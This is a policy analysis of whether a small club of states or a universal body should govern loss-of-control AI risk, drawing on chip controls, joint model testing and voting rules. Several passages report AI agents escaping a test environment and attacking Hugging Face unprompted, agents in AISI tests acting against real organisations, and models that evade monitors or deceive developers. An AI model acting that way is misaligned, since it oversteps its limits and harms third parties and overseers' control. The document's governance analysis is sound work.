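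*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a related proposal in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which an international council would decide which chips need a licence and classify the buyers, while national agencies would grant or refuse each sale.

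Suppose a company in a non-member state orders 20,000 advanced chips. The exporting country's licensing agency checks whether the buyer's government has a certified regulator. If it does, each chip enters a registry under its serial number, and auditors make random visits to confirm that the chips are still in the declared data centre. If the regulator stops doing its job, the exporting country withholds the next delivery.

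A country that receives no more chips can keep using the ones it has. If world computing capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, the country's share of the total will fall by about 70% within a year. But it will still become able to train more capable models, because algorithms are improving. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Withholding chips is therefore a good way to keep a country behind the leaders, but it only delays when that country can build a system of any given capability.

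The United States already restricts chip exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls these controls the most fully implemented way to enforce rules through hardware, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says they already make access conditional. But so far the conditions have had little to do with loss of control. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he asked for 25% of the revenue. A Chinese company cannot obtain Nvidia's best chips by accepting safety tests, so the controls give it no reason to accept them.

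Smuggling further weakens chip export controls. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little governments know about where the chips go. Trade data can help them find the front companies involved, and a registry with random audits would make resale riskier. Renting chips abroad also gets around the controls, a gap Washington moved to close only in November 2026.

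China's own production is probably the more serious limit in the long run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small number by Nvidia's standards. Chinese chips are still worse, but customers are using them. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving car company, now trains with locally made processors, which its representative described as flexible but not yet ideal in cost.

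The accord in that article's title is a nine-government effort to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China. It may help members enforce their controls, but it also gives China another reason to replace members' products. Chinese companies might have found an offer of chips in return for safety rules very attractive in 2023. They now show little interest in the H200, so such an offer would need to include better chips and a convincing promise that Washington would not withdraw them in the next trade dispute.

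This leverage is still strong over countries with no chip industry of their own. It would weaken there too if Chinese companies began exporting competitive chips in large numbers without safety conditions.

### Help for states outside the club

A club can also make good safety practice easier to adopt. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members of FATF follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest. A government worried about runaway AI might do the same if someone gave it clear rules and people who could apply them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies directly for any state that wanted it to, which would be much cheaper than building a national institute.

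Money can bring in reluctant states as well. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on an initial fund of $160 million to help developing countries give up CFCs, and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. For AI, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes subsidies for chips with built-in controls that auditors can check, starting in hospitals, farm advice services and schools. These chips would remain under some supervision wherever their owner took them. According to the paper, adoption is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

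Access to frontier models would be the most valuable reward, but also the most dangerous to give away. Ho and colleagues warn that systems powerful enough to protect a country could also be misused, and that broad access makes them easier to copy. A club could reduce this danger by running the model on its own servers and letting other governments use it there. Many poor countries would still gain little without reliable electricity and trained staff.

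Help works best for governments that want to be safe but lack the means. It has little effect on a government that understands the danger and has decided to race anyway. If the club gives too much help to everyone, states also have less reason to join. The club should share incident warnings and software patches freely, but it could reserve other help for states that adopt its rules.

### Testing the levers

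The levers are easiest to judge in specific cases. The first two cases below are about prevention. In the other two, developers or users in several countries have already put a system beyond any single government's control.

| Case | What a club could use | Would universal membership do better? |
|---|---|---|
| A major power outside the club | Shared safety methods; chip controls to gain time | Hardly, unless the power accepted inspection |
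| A small state hosting a relocated developer | Chip supply first, then listing | No, if the host does not enforce the rules |
| An openly downloadable model altered anywhere | Tests before release; defences afterwards | Only by including the countries whose developers publish such models |
| A system already running across borders | Orders to members' cloud companies; incident support | Yes, if every member can act quickly |

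If China is the major power outside the club, listing would have little effect, because Chinese developers can raise money at home. A tariff could hurt China, but it would also hurt the many countries for which China is the largest trading partner, and their governments might refuse to impose it. Chip controls can slow Chinese laboratories for some years, but only shared safety methods would make those laboratories safer in the meantime. A Chinese company that learns a better way to detect deception in its models has its own reasons to use it, whatever its government thinks of the club.

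The United States might equally stay outside the club, given Trump's opposition to global AI rules. The club would then lose much of its control over chips, which depends heavily on American companies. Its best way to apply pressure would be to restrict access to its members' markets. American developers want European and Asian customers, and the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that place models on the European market. The United States could respond with tariffs, so the club is more likely to secure test reports this way than to stop a training run.

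Universal membership would help little in either version. The United States and China both belong to the UN, and neither has let it inspect an AI laboratory. Their officials could meet at a universal body, but they can also meet through their bilateral dialogue.

A club is far stronger against a small state that lets an AI developer operate without safety rules. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, licensed hundreds of offshore banks in the 1990s, many of which existed only on paper. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) blacklisted it in 2000 and later asked members to take countermeasures. Nauru abolished the offshore banks, and FATF took it off the list in 2005. An AI developer would be easier to stop in one respect, because it needs thousands of imported chips or a cloud company willing to rent them. Members could refuse both immediately, whereas financial pressure on Nauru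 took five years to work.

This would be harder if the host were rich and already had large data centres, like the United Arab Emirates. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from an American think tank, would invite such states in. Any country where a developer above a certain computing threshold has its headquarters would become a full member, and the proposal gives the Emirates as an example. Other members would then review that country's regulators, and investors might withdraw if the reviews were bad. The invitation makes sense, provided the country must accept the rules before it can vote on them.

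Shipping shows why universal membership would not solve this problem by itself. Almost every maritime country belongs to the International Maritime Organization, which wrote the rules, yet shipowners have long registered vessels in member states that supervise them poorly. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, and they now detain unsafe ones regardless of flag. They also publish a ranking of flags and inspect ships from the worst ones more often. Access to these ports is valuable, so the inspections made owners take the rules more seriously.

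Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much harder for a club to deal with. A user can train away the safeguards and connect the model to tools that let it act on its own. The user may need only a few chips and may live in a country whose government doesn't know this is happening. A club could list that country or cut off its chip supply, but the altered model would keep running, and someone elsewhere could make the same changes.

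Computing thresholds do not help much either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in rules based on the size of a training run. A developer can make a modest addition to an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, expand a model after its initial training, or let the finished model use more computing power on each problem. Someone starting from published weights could use several of these methods without needing a licence.

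The best time to act is before a company publishes a model's weights, when one government has authority over that company. A club could require developers in its member countries to test how a model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards, and to keep the weights private if the model proved too dangerous. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models, so a club without China would leave a large gap. A universal body would close that gap only if China joined and enforced the rule, and a club that included China could do the same. No international body could recall every copy of a published model, but one could still study the model, warn system operators about likely attacks and help them repair the flaws that an altered version might exploit.

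Listing and tariffs are too slow to stop a system already running across borders. But members can reach some servers outside their own territory through their companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run well over half of the world's commercial cloud capacity, with data centres in dozens of countries, and their engineers can usually disconnect a customer remotely. If the United States belonged to the club, it could ask or order these companies to do so within hours. The club's experts could also send every government a description of the system and instructions for finding it.

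The remaining servers would belong to local companies, universities or people who do not know that an agent is using their machines, so the club would need the host state to act. Police faced a similar problem with Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, took over its servers in an operation that the EU's police agency helped coordinate. This required cooperation from the right countries but not a universal organisation. Criminals had rebuilt the network by November.

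An AI agent that could copy itself might recover much faster, and nobody would know in advance which countries it would use. A universal body would have an advantage over a club here, because it could arrange an emergency contact and a tested shutdown procedure in every country before an incident. The advantage would disappear in any country where the contact did not answer or had no power to disconnect a server. A club could get much of the same benefit through a separate emergency agreement that gave non-members free warnings and technical help in return for a promise to act on urgent requests.

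## Expertise, access to models and speed

An agreement to warn other countries about a runaway agent is useful only if someone can recognise the danger and raise the alarm in time. Advocates of a club argue that a small group of capable states would be better at recognising the danger, because its members have the specialists and the companies' trust, and would raise the alarm faster, because fewer governments would have to agree.

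### Who can evaluate a frontier model

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few organisations outside the AI companies that can find out what a frontier model can do. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, reports a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The network was simulated and designed to have no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

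An ordinary customer could not have run this test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute worked with GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before OpenAI launched it, and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. Those safeguards normally make a model refuse to help with hacking, so a tester who cannot remove them learns more about the safeguards than about what the model can do. The institute also spent five months building the test network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

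With this access, the institute could support OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. It could not say how the public version would perform. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute still described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9, because the models can probably do more than the test measured. An owner of loss-of-control risk would need further evidence, because the test measured whether a model can break into a network when asked, not how likely it is to do so unasked.

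The institute finished testing four days before OpenAI published its safety report on the model, and released its own findings two weeks after that report. It had no power to delay the launch. It has tested only OpenAI's models on this network so far, although the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) promises tests of other companies' models.

Other governments have some of the same ability. An OpenAI executive cited by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both shared information with CAISI, the American institute. The European Commission's AI Office had a staff of 140, including 40 people working on AI safety, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 more people to monitor AI companies. Private groups have some of this ability too. After OpenAI's agents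 broke into Hugging Face in July, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

The greater expertise attributed to clubs belongs to some of their members. Britain's institute would be just as skilled if it belonged to a body of 193 states. But joining such a body might affect whether companies still let it see their models and whether it could tell its fellow members what it had found.

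### The Network's joint tests

The Network's members have tested models together three times. These exercises are a good place to check whether a small membership makes it easier to share secrets.

| Exercise | Named participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore (leaders) | A trial run on one model |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom (leaders); Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
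| July 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial run as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download, and found when they compared results that seemingly small differences in method could change a model's score. This matters to an owner because two governments that get different scores for one model could easily suspect each other of bad faith.

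In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the exercise from the Australian side. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers also varied with both, so speakers of each language had to check the answers. The varied membership was an advantage here, because a club of English-speaking states would have had trouble finding the problem.

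The third exercise tested agents, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* says participants wanted to align their approaches. They mainly studied how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

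These exercises needed skill and patience but very little secrecy. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the third drew its tasks from public tests. A universal body could have organised all three, perhaps with more languages. The institute reports that needed confidential access, such as the British one on GPT-6.2 Astra, came from one government working with one company. The lists for the second and third exercises also do not name the United States, where most of the leading companies are. The Network may have shared more in private, but its published work offers little evidence that ten members can pool secrets that a larger group could not.

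### Why companies tell so few people

A company has good reasons to limit who sees an evaluation. Evidence that a model is dangerous might help rivals, hurt sales or strengthen a lawsuit against the company.

Governments also have their own reasons for secrecy. An American agency that learns of a serious weakness in widely used software may want to fix its own systems before foreign officials hear about it. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of a congressional committee separate classified briefings on their newest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The White House later set up a more formal process for reviewing models before release. So much of this process is secret that *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (2026) calls it a regulatory "black box", and even close allies may not know what American reviewers find.

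The US government can also decide who gets access. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens. Anthropic suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the government later lifted the restriction. While it lasted, a foreign evaluator needed an exception from the government, and membership in the same club as the United States did not guarantee one.

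The argument about leaks is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each government that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With n governments, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each government independently had a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three governments, 18% with ten and 98% with 193. The 2% is invented, and some governments are far more careful than others, so adding one careless member could do more harm than adding ten careful ones. Still, the risk rises as members are added, and a company that would show a dangerous result to three governments might well refuse to show it to thirty.

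Governments can get access to models through legal power and market size as well as trust. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, but later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access where necessary. The EU has 27 member states, far more than most proposed clubs, but companies want to sell there and its law applies to them.

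### Can a universal body keep a secret?

In the calculation above, n is the number of governments that hold the secret, which need not equal the number of members. A universal body could employ its own evaluators, let them see the model, and tell its members only whether the model had passed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly this way. It has about 180 member states, and its own employees inspect highly sensitive civilian sites. Its agreements with governments require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a government can reject a particular inspector. Other members learn the agency's conclusions but do not normally see an inspected site's records.

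Borrowing experts is quicker than hiring them, but it can expose those being inspected to spying. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons after 1991 relied heavily on specialists lent by governments. In 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. That year the UN replaced the commission with a new one whose staff were UN employees. The United States, the most powerful state involved, would have been a leading member of any club. A Chinese laboratory would have the same worry about evaluators on loan from CAISI, as would an American laboratory about evaluators from Shanghai.

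An AI owner would find some of this harder than the nuclear agency does. An inspector can count fuel rods without learning how to build a bomb, but a person who watches a model evade its monitors learns how the evasion works, which is the dangerous knowledge. Skilled evaluators are scarce, AI companies pay them very well, and they need up-to-date equipment. Britain's new test network lasted one round before models solved it, and an international secretariat with a slow budget process would struggle to keep replacing such equipment.

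A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to work inside the company's offices, under agreed limits on what they may take away. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) study of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is a small example. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. An owner would want to choose for itself which dates to cover. This study covered events up to 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised what had happened, so it did not assess how well the company responded.

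The nuclear precedent therefore removes much of the objection about leaks, but only where governments let inspectors in. Companies and their governments may still prefer to deal with a few partners. If so, a universal body could accept reports from the British or American institute, provided other members trusted the reports and could still question the original evaluators.

### Founding a body and agreeing a rule

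Founding a body, agreeing on a rule and responding to an incident all take time, and the same organisation can be quick at one and slow at another.

| Body | First step | Start | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Statement of intent, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months |
| UN scientific panel | Agreement in principle, September 2024 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | 11 months |
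| WAICO | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Signature of the treaty, July 2026 | 12 months |

The UN panel had no members for another six months, until the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. China ratified WAICO's treaty four months after the signing.

By these dates, the club was about twice as fast, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The Network's time is counted from when ten countries and the EU had already agreed to cooperate, while WAICO's is counted from one government's suggestion. Counting from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the Network also took a year. The Network also had no treaty to negotiate, because its members accepted no binding duties. A six-month head start still matters when AI agents' capacity doubles every four to seven months, but it isn't clear how much of that head start came from having few members.

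The Network has been much slower at producing guidance. It presented its first guide to best practice, which is non-binding, in July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting. FATF, also a small group at first, published its 40 recommendations within a year of its creation. Its founders had a narrow task and strong support from the G7.

The best example of fast rule-making comes from a universal body, the International Atomic Energy Agency. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations had picked up the radiation. The agency's members then negotiated a treaty that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They adopted it in September, five months after the accident, and it took effect in October. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined.

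Chernobyl had frightened almost every government in Europe, and the agency already had a staff and a meeting place. The treaty also required little of governments. After a serious enough AI accident, governments might agree just as fast on a duty to report such accidents, whether ten of them were negotiating or a hundred and eighty. A limit on what companies may train would take longer in either case.

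### Voting rules and emergency powers

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. Majority voting lets a body act over the objections of a minority. A veto lets particular members block a decision that everyone else supports. An organisation can also give an official emergency power to act at once, with members reviewing the decision later.

Suppose each state has a 95% chance of supporting a proposal to send out an emergency warning, and states make up their minds independently.

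| Membership and rule | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 10 states, consensus | 60% |
| 193 states, consensus | 0.005% |
| 193 states, simple majority | Almost 100% |
| 193 states, simple majority, two of them with a veto | 90% |

A larger membership makes action much less likely under consensus but makes almost no difference under majority voting. The large body with two vetoes is more likely to act than the small body that needs unanimous agreement. Consensus in a large body works better than this arithmetic suggests, because governments influence each other and a small state rarely holds out alone against a hundred others. But the voting rule still matters a great deal, and people often leave it out when they argue about membership.

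The UN Security Council has only 15 members and should be quick, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, as Russia has done repeatedly over Ukraine. The General Assembly, which has 193 members, appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. That vote was easy to win because it required nothing of the American government. A vote by the same margin to close an American data centre would not have closed it.

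In practice, the United States and China can each block any action inside their own laboratories, whatever the voting rule. Voting rules have more effect on what an owner can do without their cooperation, such as warning other states, calling a meeting or asking members to disconnect servers on their own territory.

For those tasks, delegation may be better than any vote. Under the World Health Organization's rules, which cover 196 countries, its director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing a committee of experts. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did this for mpox in July 2022, settling the matter in a day even though nine of the committee's members were against it and six in favour. Delegation can also be slow. In 2014, a predecessor declared an Ebola emergency nearly five months after Guinea reported the outbreak. And a declaration leads only to recommendations,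 which governments often ignore.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No state has demanded one, perhaps because each fears others would retaliate. But the rule shows that 193 states can agree in advance to a deadline of hours.

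AI may require deadlines that short. In the British test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into the network, according to Constantin. If an owner needed two days to assemble ministers, a model working at that speed could break into three such networks in the meantime. Real networks with defenders might take much longer to break into.

An owner could give its duty officer authority to send warnings immediately, since a false alarm would do little harm. Asking members to cut off servers is riskier, because hospitals or banks may depend on the same machines. The officer might need two or three technical experts to agree before making such a request, and it could lapse after 72 hours unless members voted to extend it. A club could adopt this procedure more easily at first, but it doesn't require a small membership.

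### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face tests both claims. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Documented event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The agents carry out the main part of the attack |
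| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | An internal alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 31 July | The European Commission says it is in talks with OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

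OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July (accounts differ), but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were behind the attack, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login details and learned that this had already happened. By then, both companies had known about the attack for about four days without knowing its source.

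It is less clear which governments knew, and when. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement but does not name the agencies. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before announcing the incident, according to one anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to say whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. On 23 July a White House official confirmed that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026).

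OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual injury or damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether this incident qualified. Congress has passed no law on the subject, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

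European law is stricter but also has a gap. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, yet Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to an exemption for testing before a product reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that one of the two models involved was already on sale in Europe. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August. OpenAI has since filed a European report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

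Suppose the Network had been a club whose members must alert each other within 24 hours. OpenAI didn't know until 19 July at the earliest, so it could not have reported sooner. If it had told CAISI on 20 July, the other members would have heard by 21 July, the day OpenAI made it public. The club's advantage would have been in the details, because its members might have received a confidential technical account that week, whereas the public waited until late August.

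It is hard to be confident that members would have used it well. The British institute is one of the world's best evaluators, but between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, it was running hacking tests with open access to the internet. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no resulting harm, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing. It admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it changed its practice only after its own incident, despite the public warning.

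A universal forum with a similar duty would have had one advantage, because it could have heard from the victim. If Hugging Face had reported through a national contact on 16 July, and the forum had asked every member that day whether any developer had lost track of an agent, OpenAI might have checked its records three or four days sooner. Both companies are American, so the US government could have connected the reports on its own if it had received both. If the victim had been in Brazil or Indonesia, a club without those countries would have had to rely on the news. There were other victims to find, since OpenAI (2026) later identified four accounts on other online services that its agents had used.

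An alert to 193 governments that explained how the agents got in could also have helped criminals repeat the attack before anyone had repaired the flaws. To reduce that risk, the forum could have described the warning signs and protective steps first and held back the method.

The universal bodies that existed in July could have done none of this. Governments signed WAICO's treaty on the day of Hugging Face's announcement, but the United States did not sign. The UN's Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, added the case to its public database of AI incidents as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but that entry is a record for researchers and did not summon anyone.

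Neither a club nor a universal body would have had much power to act. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had led it. If OpenAI had refused, only American authorities could have compelled it. The White House had restricted two companies' models at short notice in June. Members of either body could have asked it to do so again, and secured their own networks while they waited.

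Help with the response did cross between the rival camps. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the safeguards on American models prevented this, so the company used a Chinese model instead.

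## Legitimacy and the Global South

When an AI agent is spreading through rented servers, an international owner may have to ask a government to disconnect a data centre before anyone has proved that the agent is there. The government is more likely to agree if it believes the owner has a right to ask. Advocates of a universal forum argue that only a body open to every state can have that right.

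### The right to make rules

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other, so the compliance it gets may not match what it deserves.

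Buchanan and Keohane reject two simple tests of normative legitimacy. The first is state consent, but a poor country may sign a treaty because it has no realistic alternative, and a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what the population wants. The second is to hold international bodies to the democratic standards people apply to governments, which is unrealistic because the world has no common electorate.

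Their own standard has three minimum conditions: the institution must not persistently take part in violating basic human rights, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could, and it must broadly follow its own procedures and pursue its declared goals. Democratic states must also continue to consent to it, and outsiders need enough information to check and challenge what it does.

Fair participation and good results both count toward legitimacy under this standard, but neither is enough by itself. A forum could give 193 states an equal hearing and still fail the condition about benefits because it did nothing useful. If the United States and China secretly disabled servers in Kenya to stop a runaway agent, the result might be excellent, but Kenya would not have given them authority over its servers or had a chance to question the decision.

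Buchanan and Keohane also hold that people have a reason to comply with a legitimate institution's rules without judging each rule on its merits. Most international bodies can take months to persuade their members, but an owner of loss-of-control risk may have only hours. It would therefore depend more than most on governments acting before they examine the evidence.

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical study of the standard, describes a concern in the literature that international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it. The condition about benefits is harder to apply to AI, because if an owner prevents a catastrophe, nothing visible happens, and critics can say that nothing would have happened anyway. In years without incidents, governments would have to judge the owner mainly by its procedures and how openly it reports its findings.

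### Should exposed states have a say?

The argument for including states without frontier laboratories starts from the principle that people should have some influence over decisions that could do them serious harm. Testing rules written in Washington or Beijing help determine how much danger people in Ghana face. Ghana earns very little from frontier AI and cannot opt out of the risk. According to Xinhua, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

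States in the Global South have had little influence so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN expert advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them, and that only seven countries took part in all of them.

Defenders of a club usually reply that an ineffective body fails these states too. People in Ghana have a greater interest in staying alive than in being heard. If a universal forum needs three years to agree on a weak testing rule, and a club could agree on a strict one in six months, Ghanaians may well be safer without a seat.

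This reply is good where exclusion does produce stricter rules. But any club can claim that it does, and the Network has kept its membership small without agreeing on any binding rule. The reply is also much weaker for tasks that need the excluded states' help. A government that nobody consulted may hesitate to switch off a data centre on the club's advice, and the delay would endanger the members too.

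A state can also have a say without having a veto. It might have the right to receive warnings, see the reasons for a decision, demand a meeting, or vote. A state's claim to a say is strongest when the owner wants something done on that state's territory. The claim is weaker over the details of how to test an unreleased model, because wider access makes leaks more likely and few governments could improve the test.

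### Resentment of a suppliers' club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the best precedent for a club whose rules fall mainly on outsiders. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. Those meetings grew into the group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. It has no legal authority over buyers, but a country that doesn't meet its conditions may struggle to buy a reactor.

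Many developing countries resented this. They had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons partly because the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. A smaller group had then added conditions without giving them a vote. After suppliers refused them sensitive technology, Argentina and Brazil developed their own ways to enrich uranium. The resentment did not last, and both countries later accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities and joined the group in the 1990s. But by then they had mastered a technology that the controls were supposed to keep from spreading.

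The Nuclear Suppliers Group damaged its reputation most in September 2008, when it exempted India from its export rules. Since 1992 its members had generally agreed to supply only countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. India had not done so, had nuclear weapons, and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted to sell India reactors and pressed for the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected, but they eventually gave way.

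Defenders of the exception can point out that India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection. Critics can object that countries that had kept the rules for decades received nothing comparable, and that Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. India applied for membership in 2016 but is still not a member, and China has led the opposition.

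By Buchanan and Keohane's conditions, the group failed mainly by setting aside its own rule for a country its most powerful member wanted to please. A club that sold advanced chips only to countries with certified regulators would face the same temptation. It might certify a wealthy ally despite a weak regulator and refuse Ethiopia for the same weakness. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting buyers appeal would make this harder. Buyers would probably still resent the club because they had not written the criteria.

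### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has done the most to include everyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution. Speaking for the G77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, Iraq's representative told the Assembly that those countries had to participate fully in shaping AI governance (Pan, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*).

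The UN chose the panel's 40 experts from candidates in about 140 countries, and they serve for three years. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. A government that distrusts warnings from a Californian company or a British institute may take a warning more seriously when experts from its own region have signed it.

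According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's first report warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This warning is in tension with the co-chairs' refusal to recommend policies, since somebody must decide how much evidence is enough. The refusal was only partly their choice, because the General Assembly had asked for a report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel could still help an owner a good deal within that limit. For example, it could report that models of a certain kind had become able to copy themselves to outside machines, which would be a finding and not a recommendation. Governments could agree in advance to meet whenever the panel made such a finding.

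The panel currently has no duty to look for one between annual reports. It plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The last might cover controls on runaway AI, but none is specifically about loss of control.

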